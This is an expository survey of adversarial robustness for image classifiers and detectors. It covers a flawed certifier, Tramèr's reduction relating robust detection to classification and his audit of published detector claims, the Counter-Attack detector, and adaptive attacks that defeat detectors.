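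Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code and found that it certified any output whose scores were all equal, whatever the value of ε, even though the lead is then zero and the rule should certify nothing. An attacker who has the weights can exploit this error by searching for an input that makes every score zero. They confirmed that this search succeeds on models for MNIST, CIFAR10 and a dataset of clothing images.

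A separate bug affected the Lipschitz constants. Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network trained without robust training and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last. These changes roughly cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before. But the certifier computed constants that were far too small, and it reported 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at an l2 distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of them. Rounding errors could also produce a constant of zero for networks with very small weights.

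The researchers reported the two bugs to the developers and wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code itself. The new certifier calculates with exact fractions, but the network it certifies still runs on rounded numbers, so some risk of a wrong certificate remains. Anyone who receives a certificate from software without such a proof can at least test it by attacking the system inside the certified radius. A single successful attack there refutes the certificate, and such attacks refuted 8,682 certificates in this study.

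## Fourteen published detectors tested against a proof

Finding the exact radius of a system with a detector requires the detector's weights. In 2022 Tramèr proposed a much easier way to check claims about detectors, which requires only their published error rates. It relies on a proof that anyone with a robust detector could, given unlimited computing time, turn it into a classifier that is robust at half the distance. If that classifier would be far more robust than any that researchers have built, there is good reason to doubt the published rates. Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, and 12 failed.

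### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Let F be the whole system, which either returns a label or rejects the input. Its robust risk with detection at distance ε is the probability, for a randomly drawn clean input x with correct label y, that F either fails to return y on x or returns a wrong label on some x′ within ε of x. This equals 1 minus its robust accuracy with detection. If F cannot reject inputs, this is the ordinary robust risk.

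Now build a classifier G that never rejects. Given a possibly altered input x̂, it follows these steps:

1. Run F on x̂. If F returns a label, return that label.
2. If F rejects x̂, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that F accepts, and return F's label for x′.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose F is robust with detection on x up to distance ε, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If F accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If F rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and F accepts it. The search may return a different input x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

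d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

F gives the right label to every input it accepts within ε of x, so its label for x′ is right. G is therefore correct on every input within ε/2 of x. This holds for each x on which F is robust, so G's robust risk at ε/2 is at most F's robust risk with detection at ε. G also keeps F's accuracy on clean inputs, because it copies every label F returns.

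In the earlier example on a line, the clean input is at 0, the classifier errs from 1 onwards, and the detector rejects everything from 1 up to 3. Suppose ε is 2.9, just below the radius with detection. At 1.4, F rejects, and G searches up to 1.45 away. The only accepted points in that range are below 1, where the label is right, so G answers correctly at a point that the original classifier got wrong. At 1.6, the range also includes accepted points just above 3, where the label is wrong, so G may fail.

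The factor of two relates F to G, not F to the classifier inside it, so the tripled radius on the line does not contradict the theorem.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. This method restores 000 from 100, but if two bits flip and 000 becomes 110, it wrongly gives 111. In the analogy, a clean input is a valid message, a perturbation is noise, and G repairs an altered input by finding an accepted one nearby.

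### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

The converse construction turns a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 into a system that is robust with detection at distance ε. Given an input x̂, the new system runs the classifier and then searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently. If one exists, the system rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

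Suppose the classifier gives the right label y to every input within ε/2 of x. The new system then accepts x and labels it correctly, because the search around x finds no other label. Suppose an attacker finds an x̂ within ε of x that the system accepts with label ŷ. The system accepts x̂ only if the classifier returns ŷ on every input within ε/2 of it. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so its label must be both y and ŷ. Therefore ŷ = y, and the system labels x̂ correctly.

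Tramèr states this result for every metric, but the proof requires a midpoint between two inputs, which the l2 and l-infinity norms guarantee and some other metrics don't. For example, if distance is the number of changed tokens, two texts that differ in three tokens have no text within 1.5 of both. The converse still holds for token counts when ε is even, so the loss is at most one token.

A more serious drawback is lower clean accuracy. The new system rejects every clean input that lies within ε/2 of an input that the classifier labels differently, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. If a classifier is right on 94% of clean images but robust on only 75%, the new system would answer correctly on 75% and reject the other 19% that the classifier labelled correctly.

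A certified classifier gives a practical version of this construction. The system accepts an input only if it can prove that the label is constant nearby, and rejects it otherwise. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, guarantee in this way that they detect all adversarial examples up to a stated size, but may also flag some harmless inputs. Because certificates sometimes fail on inputs that really are robust, such a system rejects more than the ideal one would. (Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack replaces the proof with an attack.)

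### Two searches that are too expensive to run

Both constructions have to search a whole region around every input they receive. If F is a deep network, this search is non-convex and raises the same difficulties as computing an exact radius. A quick approximate search would void the guarantees. If G misses the accepted inputs near x̂, its output is a guess, and if the detector in the converse misses a nearby input with a different label, it may accept an attack.

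The theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable classifier, and a fast robust detector could exist for a task that has no fast robust classifier. So proofs that learning a robust classifier would take too much computation do not carry over to detectors.

What does carry over is anything that limits all classifiers, including slow ones. G uses the trained detector unchanged and does its extra work only when it receives an input, so it needs no additional training data. If a task requires a certain amount of data for a classifier that is robust at distance ε, it requires at least as much for a detector that is robust at 2ε. The same goes for proofs that some tasks force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. (For the trade-off, Tramèr prints a bound on detectors at ε/2, but his theorem gives it at 2ε.)

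G also needs only F's answers, so the theorem applies to hidden detectors as well as open ones. An outsider could not run G because it would take far too many queries, but could still ask whether G's implied accuracy is believable.

### What published error rates imply

Few papers on detectors report robust risk with detection. Many report a classification error, a false-positive rate and a rate of missed attacks, and Tramèr combines these into a bound:

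robust risk with detection ≤ classification error + false-positive rate + missed-attack rate.

The system can fail on an input only if the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector rejects the clean version, or an attack gets through. Adding the three rates counts some inputs twice, such as a clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector rejects. The implied robust accuracy may therefore exceed the bound, which would make the claim even harder to believe.

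The method needs both detector rates measured at the same threshold, and the missed-attack rate measured at a stated distance. It cannot check a vendor's claim that a detector "catches 99% of attacks" if the vendor gives no distance. Tramèr left out papers that report only an AUC, a single score that summarises performance over all thresholds. The selection of the 14 detectors depended partly on which papers were easy to translate, so 12 in 14 is not an estimate for detectors in general.

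*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the fourteen detectors. On CIFAR-10, the system had a classification error of 5%. Against adaptive attacks at l2 distances up to 4, the detector missed at most 19% at a false-positive rate of at most 20%. The robust risk is therefore at most 5% + 19% + 20% = 44%, so the implied robust accuracy with detection is at least 56% at distance 4. The theorem then gives a slow classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, where the best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

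Tramèr concludes that stronger attacks would probably break the detector. That seems right, although the 10% baseline is rough. He took his CIFAR-10 baselines from one earlier paper and did not train a new classifier for each distance. A classifier trained specifically for distance 2 might have done better, but it would have had to do much better to reach 56%.

The same detector's results on MNIST are even harder to defend. The published rates imply at least 74% robust accuracy with detection at an l2 distance of 8.9, which is much more than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. Within that distance, an attacker can often replace a 4 with a genuine 9, which contains nothing abnormal to detect.

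Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as covering every attack. Tramèr accepts their figures as worst-case estimates because he wants to find out what the claims would imply if they were true. Failing the check does not provide an attack, so it gives no upper bound on the detector's radius for any input. Passing it is not evidence of robustness either, since a false claim can be modest enough to look plausible.

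### The verdicts against current scores

Tramèr's baselines date from 2022 or earlier, and classifiers have improved since. The usual record of progress is a public leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, which measures robust accuracy with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives these top scores from the leaderboard:

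| Images | Distance | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible in 2026. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first.

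Few of these distances match the ones in the audit, but the results still limit robust accuracy at the audit's distances, because a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the permitted distance grows and cannot exceed its clean accuracy. If no listed classifier exceeds 75.28% at 8/255, none exceeds it at 10/255 either. The next table applies this reasoning to all 16 claims in the audit (two of the detectors appear on two datasets).

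| Images | Distance ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Classifier baseline at ε/2 | Verdict with current scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% | could change |
| MNIST | l2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% | probably stands |
| MNIST | l2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% | stands |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% | stands |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% | could change |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% | probably stands |
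| CIFAR-10 | l2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% | probably stands |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 85% | stands |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% | passed in 2022 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% | stands |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 44% | stands |
| ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% | could change |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 2/255 | 68% | 55% | could change |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 2/255 | 30% | 55% | passed in 2022 |
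| ImageNet | l-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% | stands |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 26/255 | 7% | 5% | could change |

Four of the CIFAR-10 verdicts hold because the claims exceed what any listed classifier could reach. The 96% claim, for example, is above the clean accuracy of all 98 robust models on the l-infinity leaderboard, which is at most 95.23% by Bunzel's figures. The MNIST verdict at 8.9 holds however much classifiers improve. If two images of different digits are less than 8.9 apart, their midpoint is within 4.45 of both, and no classifier can give it both labels.

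The ImageNet claim of 68% is the most likely to have become plausible. It requires a classifier with 68% robust accuracy at 1/255. The current leader scores 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% at 4/255, so its accuracy at 1/255 must lie between those figures. Linear interpolation gives about 75%, though the real curve may not be straight.

The claims marked "probably stands" are 27 to 46 percentage points above their baselines, and the leaderboard has no score at a comparable distance. An older copy of the RobustBench page, with entries up to late 2020, lists top CIFAR-10 scores of 65.87% at 8/255 and 80.53% at 0.5. Those top scores have since risen by about 9 and 7 points. Gains of that size could overturn the verdict on the 43% claim, but they are far too small to overturn the verdicts on the 75% and 56% claims.

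Tramèr describes all 12 failures as implying robustness far beyond the state of the art. That overstates a few of them, since the gaps between 7% and 5% and between 43% and 36% are not large. Even where a verdict changes, the detector gains little credibility, because the change would show only that classifiers built years later, usually by compute-intensive training on adversarial examples, had reached the robustness its paper implied. Many of the detectors are simple statistical tests on a network's internal values, and stronger attacks have since broken several of them.

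### Certified detectors

The claimed accuracy of a certified detector is a proven lower bound, provided the certification software is correct. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, trained networks with certified detection by adding an "abstain" label to the ordinary ones. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) explain the verification condition in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. For every wrong label k and every permitted perturbation, either the right label or the abstain label must score at least as high as k.

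The method checks this with interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. If the final ranges rule out every wrong label, the method certifies the image. This takes only about two passes through the network, but the ranges grow looser with each layer, so the method fails to certify many images that are safe.

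On CIFAR-10, the certified robust accuracy with detection was about 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255 in the l-infinity norm. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. He found what one would expect from the theorem, which is roughly equal accuracy when the detector's distance is twice the classifier's. However, the systems with detection lost much of their accuracy on clean images, where Sheikholeslami and colleagues report an error of 55.6% for the system at 8/255 and 66.37% for the one at 16/255.

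Tramèr takes the match as support for his view that current techniques achieve robust detection at about twice the radius of robust classification. The support is fairly weak, because it rests on only two pairs of numbers and, as he acknowledges, the theorem is less informative for certified systems. With unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point in the region, so a slow classifier that beats the certified state of the art would not be surprising.

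Certified scores depend on the verification method as well as the network. Baharlouei and colleagues show this with 400 points and a small network that has two abstain labels. Interval bounds failed to verify 13 points. When they added a layer that merged the two labels into one, which left the network's decisions equivalent, the bounds failed on 21. They also report that several abstain labels, with a training method that uses all of them, gave verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than 5% better than one label did. An improvement of five points at 8/255 would put the detector above the 39% that had seemed to match closely, though certified classifiers may have improved too.

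### Metrics, averages and slow classifiers

The proof that turns a detector into a classifier uses the triangle inequality, so it requires a true metric. Tramèr gives adversarial patches as a case where the inequality fails. A patch is a small area of an image that the attacker may change freely, and its size is usually the number of adjacent pixels in it. An attacker can place one small patch in a corner and another in the opposite corner, but no single small patch produces the combined change. Two small changes can therefore produce an image far from the original, and G's search may return an input that the detector's guarantee does not cover. The audit cannot assess patch detectors without some other measure of size.

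The theorem does not cover a safety filter that only flags or passes a text, for a different reason. Such a filter is a classifier with two labels and no option to reject, so there is no easier detection task to compare it with.

The audit also relies on published rates and leaderboard scores, which are shares of a test set, while the proof applies to one input at a time. A detector may protect a particular CIFAR-10 image at distance 4 even if the claim that it protects 56% of them at that distance is implausible. For someone who wants the radius for a given input, the audit is only a reason to distrust the developers' general claims.

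The most important question is whether slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. If they can, a detector could be as robust as claimed without contradiction, because the baselines all come from fast classifiers. Tramèr admits that nobody knows, but he gives reasons for doubt. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that robustness requires more data however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already achieves 100% robust accuracy on the training images, which suggests that the difficulty is generalising from limited data, not a lack of computing power. Finally, G can use unlimited computation only to search around an input, not to retrain the network.

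Slow classifiers provably do better than fast ones on some artificial tasks. Tramèr considers these tasks unnatural, and points out that human vision handles small perturbations of ordinary photographs without an enormous search. These arguments make a large advantage for slow classifiers unlikely on photographs, but they do not rule it out. Nobody can test this directly at scale, because the classifiers are too slow to run.

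The factor of two also assumes that the developers fix the system before it receives any test inputs. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) study a defender who can train on the unlabelled test inputs, including altered ones, before answering. They use Tramèr's converse construction to prove that adding rejection lets such a defender tolerate perturbations three times as large, although the method may fail to find a suitable model. The theoretical version is again too slow to run. A practical algorithm based on it reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and they compare this with 66.6% for the best earlier result at the same distance. By the audit's reasoning, the fairer comparison is with a classifier at 4/255, where Tramèr's baseline was already 79%.

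## A detector that rejects inputs close to a decision boundary

Tramèr's converse construction accepts an input only if the classifier gives every nearby input the same label. Counter-Attack, a detector that Marro and Lombardi published in 2023, follows the same rule and checks it by running an adversarial attack on each input before answering. If a small change alters the label, the input lies close to a decision boundary, where the regions of two labels meet, and the system rejects it. The rule is simple enough that one can prove a bound on the radius with detection.

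### The guarantee up to ε

The operator chooses a norm and a threshold ε. For each input, Counter-Attack searches for the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. If the two are at most ε apart, it rejects the original input. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's label. In the exact version, a solver finds the true nearest differently labeled input, so the system accepts an input only if the classifier's label is constant within ε of it.

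Suppose an attacker changes x into some x′ at most ε away, and the classifier gives x′ a different label. Counter-Attack searches around x′. Distance is symmetric, so x lies within ε of x′, and x has a different label from x′. The search therefore finds x or something nearer, and the system rejects x′. No accepted input within ε of x can have a different label from x. (The printed theorem covers attacks of radius "greater than or equal to" ε, which must be a slip, since the proof covers distances up to ε.)

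The guarantee also carries over to other norms. A check in the l-infinity norm at ε rules out l2 attacks up to ε, because the l2 norm of a change is never smaller than its l-infinity norm. A check in the l2 norm gives a weaker guarantee against l-infinity attacks. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, an l2 check at 2.8 covers l-infinity attacks only up to 0.1.

This guarantee does less for the radius with detection than it seems to, because any increase in the radius has to come from distances beyond ε. If Counter-Attack accepts a correctly labelled clean input, the classifier alone withstands every change up to ε. If it rejects the clean input, R_det is zero by definition. The detector does withhold wrong answers within ε of rejected clean inputs, which may be valuable but does not increase R_det.

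### Protection out to 2ε

Marro and Lombardi do not state how far protection extends for a clean input that passes the check. The bound below is an inference from their rule and the midpoint argument in the previous section. If the system accepts two inputs x and x′ that are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of each, so x and x′ have the same label. R_det(x) is therefore at least 2ε whenever the system accepts x and labels it correctly.

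A small extension gives a better bound. Start at an accepted input x′ with a wrong label and move straight towards x. For the first ε of the way, every input has the wrong label, since otherwise the system would have rejected x′. The point reached is still misclassified, so it is at least R(x) from x. Therefore

R_det(x) ≥ R(x) + ε

for every correctly labelled clean input that the system accepts.

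Suppose ε is 1, the clean input is at 0 on a number line, and the classifier is right below 1.5 and wrong from 1.5 upward. Counter-Attack accepts the clean input, because the nearest error is more than 1 away, and rejects everything between 0.5 and 2.5. Detection therefore raises the radius from 1.5 to 2.5. If the boundary moves to 1.01, the radius with detection is 2.01, barely above 2ε. If it moves to 0.9, Counter-Attack rejects the clean input and the radius with detection falls to zero.

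With the boundary at 1.01, the system also starts rejecting correct answers once the change to the input reaches about 0.01. In general, the system is guaranteed to accept an altered input only if the change is smaller than R(x) − ε. An attacker who only wants to trigger the fallback may need almost no change, and this does not count as a failure under R_det.

Rounding can break the 2ε argument, because the midpoint of two images may not be an image. Suppose pixels take whole-number brightness values and ε is 1 in the l2 norm. Counter-Attack then compares an image only with those that differ by one step in a single pixel. If x′ differs from x by one step in each of three pixels, their distance is √3, which is less than 2ε. But their midpoint has fractional brightness values, and no valid image is within 1 of both. The classifier could therefore give one label to x and all its neighbours and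 another to x′ and all its neighbours, and the system would accept both.

In the l-infinity norm, this problem does not arise if ε is a whole number of brightness steps, because rounding each half-step up or down keeps the result within ε of both images. In other cases, the operator can let the attack search fractional pixel values too, which restores the midpoints but causes more rejections. Rounding does not affect the guarantee up to ε, which does not depend on midpoints.

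### The attacker's problem beyond ε

An attacker who may change the input by some ε′ larger than ε has to solve the following problem:

there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε′ and f(x′) ≠ f(x), such that for all x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε, f(x″) = f(x′).

An ordinary attack only requires that there is a suitable x′, and running the network once is enough to check a proposed one. Here the attacker must also know that no input within ε of x′ has a different label. This requires proving robustness, and no one knows a way to give short proofs of robustness in general. Running Counter-Attack on one input takes a single search and is NP-hard, whereas fooling it takes a search over candidates that each need such a check. Marro and Lombardi prove that fooling it is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class they also found for robust training. If the usual conjectures hold, fooling the exact detector is therefore harder in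 the worst case than running it.

The hardness proof starts from a logical formula with two groups of variables, a and b. Deciding whether some choice of a makes the formula false for every b is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Each input coordinate encodes one variable from each group. The a variable is false if the coordinate is below ½ and true if it is above ½. Within each half, the b variable is false in the lower quarter and true in the upper quarter. The network keeps the clean input's label if the formula is true or some coordinate is exactly ½, and otherwise outputs the other label.

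Suppose there is one coordinate, the clean input is ½ and ε is 0.3. If the formula is "a and b", the attacker can submit 0.1. Counter-Attack then searches from −0.2 to 0.4, where a is always false. The formula is therefore false for both values of b, so every point in that range has the new label and the system accepts the attack. If the formula is "a or b", the same search finds the old label at 0.3, where b is true, so the system rejects the input. The attacker cannot fix the value of b, because any accepted input must be more than 0.3 from ½, and the search around such an input covers both values of b.

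The clean input in this example would fail the check, because the point at ¼ has the new label and is only 0.25 away. Every starting input in the proof for the l-infinity norm also fails, so R_det is zero for all of them. The proof as published therefore doesn't show that attacks are hard when the clean input passes. It looks easy to repair, for instance by adding a coordinate that the attacker must move a long way before the formula affects the label.

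### What the hardness result leaves open

This hardness result, like those for undefended networks, concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how many trained networks or typical inputs are hard to attack. Attacking an undefended ReLU network is also one level harder than running it in the same hierarchy, yet ordinary attacks in UG100 came within a few percent of the true distance on average. Marro and Lombardi show that no detector can achieve a gap of more than one level. By this measure, Counter-Attack gives its operator the same kind of advantage that the owner of an undefended network already has, which has not prevented successful attacks.

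They expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool when ε′ is much larger than ε, because the attacker can then choose a point in a wrong label's region that is far from any boundary. On the number line with the boundary at 1.5, every point beyond 2.5 works.

Access to the running system also helps an attacker. The attacker can submit candidates without first proving that they will pass, because the defender's solver does that check, which takes the most computation, and the response reveals the result. The attacker still has to find good candidates, so the problem is still formally hard.

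### Replacing the exact attack

An exact solver is too slow for most networks, so Marro and Lombardi consider two substitutes. One is a heuristic attack, which searches for a nearby input with a different label but may miss the nearest one. If it finds one within ε, the input is close to a boundary, so this version raises no false alarms. If it finds none, the input may still be close to a boundary, and the system may accept an attack within ε. In the one-number network from the section on exact radii, the attack that follows the slope stops at 3, while the nearest error is at 2.5. With ε at 2.7, the exact version rejects the clean input and the heuristic version accepts it.

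The other substitute is to compute a lower bound on the distance to the boundary and accept an input only if the bound exceeds ε. This detector rejects every input within ε of the boundary, but when the bound is too loose, it also rejects some that are farther away. Acceptance still proves that the label is constant within ε, so the guarantee up to ε and the 2ε inference both hold, whereas neither holds with a heuristic attack.

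A "false alarm" here is a rejected input that has no decision boundary within ε. The exact version has no false alarms, but it can still have a high false-positive rate.

The detector can also combine the two substitutes. It can quickly reject many inputs close to a boundary using a heuristic attack, and accept many far from one using a lower bound. It then needs the exact solver only for inputs that neither method settles, and can reject those by default if time runs out.

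*Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, Marro's earlier thesis on Counter-Attack, proposes subtracting a buffer from the heuristic distance before comparing it with ε. If an attack always came within a known factor of the true distance, the right buffer would eliminate missed cases. But as explained in the section on exact radii, no fast method can guarantee such a factor for every ReLU network unless P = NP, so in practice the operator has to fit the buffer to data.

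Marro and Lombardi tested this on UG100 by fitting a cautious line that should overestimate the true distance for only 1% of images. On images left out of the fit, the line overestimated the distance for between 0.91% and 1.30% of images in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and for 4.14% in the other. These are good results for ordinary test images, but an attacker will look for an image on which the defender's attack does unusually badly. Marro argues that this search is harder than an ordinary attack and that the defender has the advantage of knowing the true model. Both points are plausible, but neither gives a bound on the radius.

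The thesis lists five earlier defences that also attack each incoming input, and researchers had already broken two of them. Those defences looked for supposed signs of tampering, such as an unusually slow attack, rather than measuring the distance to a boundary, so their failures are only indirect evidence that Counter-Attack can be broken.

### Costs of the exact version

The exact version has to solve a hard optimisation problem for every input. In the main runs for UG100, Marro and Lombardi allowed the solver up to two hours per image. The solver proved the exact distance for every image on a network with 1,922 parameters, but for only 56% of images on one with 11,330. Counter-Attack needs less computation because the solver can stop once it has proved whether the distance is above or below ε. An attacker could still submit inputs chosen to take the solver a long time.

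The exact version also rejects legitimate inputs near boundaries, and how many depends on the classifier. For one UG100 network, the plotted distances reach only about 0.03, so at the common ε of 8/255, or 0.031, Counter-Attack would reject practically every plotted image. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend it as a complement to robust training, which moves boundaries away from ordinary inputs. The rejected inputs may include many that the classifier gets wrong. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), which earlier proposed rejecting inputs by their radius, found that correctly classified inputs had much larger radii on average than misclassified ones, whether or not anyone had altered them.

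Finally, the exact solver needs white-box access to the classifier. A heuristic version could use an attack that only queries the classifier, but it would give no guarantee. A company that rents Counter-Attack from a vendor would have to hand over its classifier's weights or use the vendor's classifier.

If the company can trust that the vendor runs the exact version at a stated ε, it can bound the radius with one query. If the system accepts a clean input and labels it correctly, the radius with detection is at least 2ε, subject to the rounding problem. But the company cannot confirm by queries alone that the hidden detector follows this rule everywhere, so it needs other evidence about the code, such as an audit.

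### Cheaper checks

The certifier that Tobler and colleagues wrote in Dafny is a lower-bounding check. It computes Lipschitz constants by multiplying upper bounds on how much each layer can stretch a distance, which is valid because a ReLU never increases a distance. A system that rejects every uncertified output would have the same guarantees as Counter-Attack in the l2 norm, as long as rounding in the network itself causes no error. It would raise more false alarms, though, because the layers rarely all reach their maximum stretch on the same input.

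A detector could also use the logit margin, the gap between the classifier's two highest scores, which takes even less compute because it requires no search and no Lipschitz constant. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the margin ranks inputs in the same order as their distance to the boundary, using robustly trained CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 models and distances estimated with an attack. The correlation was strong for most models, up to 0.86, but weaker for two, where the margin was much worse at picking out vulnerable images. They also prove that a threshold on the margin can separate vulnerable from robust inputs perfectly at every ε only if the two rankings agree completely.

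The margin is therefore useful for choosing which inputs to send to a slower check, but it does not certify a radius. The correlations come from ordinary test images, and an adaptive attacker can search directly for a misclassified input with a large margin.

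## Image detectors under attacks that adapt to them

Finding the radius with detection means solving an adaptive attacker's problem perfectly:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≤ τ,

where g is the detector's score and τ its threshold. A solver can do this for small networks with known weights. For larger networks, evaluators use local search, which makes one small improvement after another and stops when no small change helps. The upper bound that such a search gives may be far too high.

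### A pocket that a local search misses

Suppose an input is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane, the clean input is the origin, and distance is measured in the l2 norm. The classifier errs wherever x₁ is at least 1. The detector rejects these errors if |x₂| is below 2, except in a disc of radius 0.1 around (1.3, 0). It accepts all other inputs.

The classifier's radius without the detector is 1. The nearest accepted error is the point of the disc closest to the origin, (1.2, 0), so the radius with the detector is 1.2. Outside the disc, the nearest accepted errors are (1, 2) and (1, −2), both at distance √5, or about 2.24. A search that reaches (1, 2) stops there, because all the other accepted errors nearby are farther from the origin, and returns 2.24, almost twice the true radius.

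The search is non-convex because a line between two accepted errors can leave the set of accepted errors. For example, the line from (1, 2) to (1, −2) passes through (1, 0), which the detector rejects. Restarting from random points might help in the plane, where the disc covers 0.2% of the area within 2.24 of the origin. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 would fill only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the corresponding volume, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions. An attacker with the detector's weights may find such a small region if the score slopes down towards it, but a flat score doesn't indicate that the region exists.

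### Why adding the two losses can stall

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that attacks on undefended classifiers improved when researchers swapped the goal and the constraint. Researchers had been looking for the smallest change that causes an error, and they switched to fixing a maximum size ε and looking for the change within it that most misleads the classifier. This is easier because the inputs within ε form a convex set, and the search can move back to the nearest permitted input whenever it steps outside. With a detector, the swap no longer removes the difficulty, because the attack must both fool the classifier and evade the detector. Both conditions are non-linear, and only one can become the goal, so the other remains as a constraint.

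The usual workaround is to minimise the classifier loss plus λ times the detector loss. In the plane, an attacker could use 1 − x₁ as the classifier loss and 2 − |x₂| as the detector loss, since any point where neither is above zero is an accepted error. If ε is 2.3, the point (1, 2) is just within reach. With λ = 1, the sum is lowest at (1.63, 1.63), where the classifier is wrong by a wide margin but the detector rejects the input. With λ = 3, it is lowest at (0.73, 2.18), where the classifier is right. Only values of λ between about 1.76 and 2.07 lead to an accepted error.

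Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem perturbation waste, because the search uses part of the permitted change on a condition it has already met. The attacker doesn't know the right λ in advance, and in a real network a value that suits the end of the search may not suit the start.

Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, lowers one loss at a time. Each step lowers the classifier loss if the classifier doesn't give the answer the attacker wants, and the detector loss if it does. In the plane, this leads close to (1, 2) without any λ.

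Selective steps can still undo one another if lowering one loss raises the other. Suppose the classifier loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the detector loss in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). A full step along the first raises the detector loss by 0.8. Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of the step that affects the detector loss, which leaves (0.36, 0.48). This step lowers the classifier loss by less but, to a first approximation, leaves the detector loss unchanged. If the directions are exactly opposite, nothing remains of the step, so this method can stall too. Both methods would miss the pocket in the plane unless they happened to start near it.

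### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker did not know there was a detector, the second knew how it was trained but did not have the trained detector or the exact training data, and the third knew everything about it. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed even against the first attacker, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks.

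Against the fully informed attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. For the detectors with the clearest comparisons, the following table gives the mean l2 distance between the original images and the altered images that the attacks found.

| Detector | Images | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
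| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Test of how typical the inner values are | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

These are averages of upper bounds from attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, so the true radii may be smaller. The first row shows that a detection rate is a poor guide to the radius. That detector caught 98.5% of attacks by the uninformed attacker, but the informed attacker succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger than before.

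The gains on MNIST often did not carry over to photographs. The test of typical inner values was the most effective on MNIST but useless on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of altered images as more typical than the originals. Another detector relied on a statistical difference that arises because ordinary attacks disturb the blank borders around MNIST digits. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such borders, so the difference disappeared.

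The success of attacks on the detector based on randomised runs also depended heavily on the evaluator's choice of loss. This detector flags an input if the classifier's answers vary when some neurons are switched off at random. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by combining the classifier and the detector into one function, which had worked against other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to the combined function, whose values varied so much in scale that no single weight suited the whole search. They then searched for images that fooled many randomised copies of the classifier at once, and succeeded 98% of the time.

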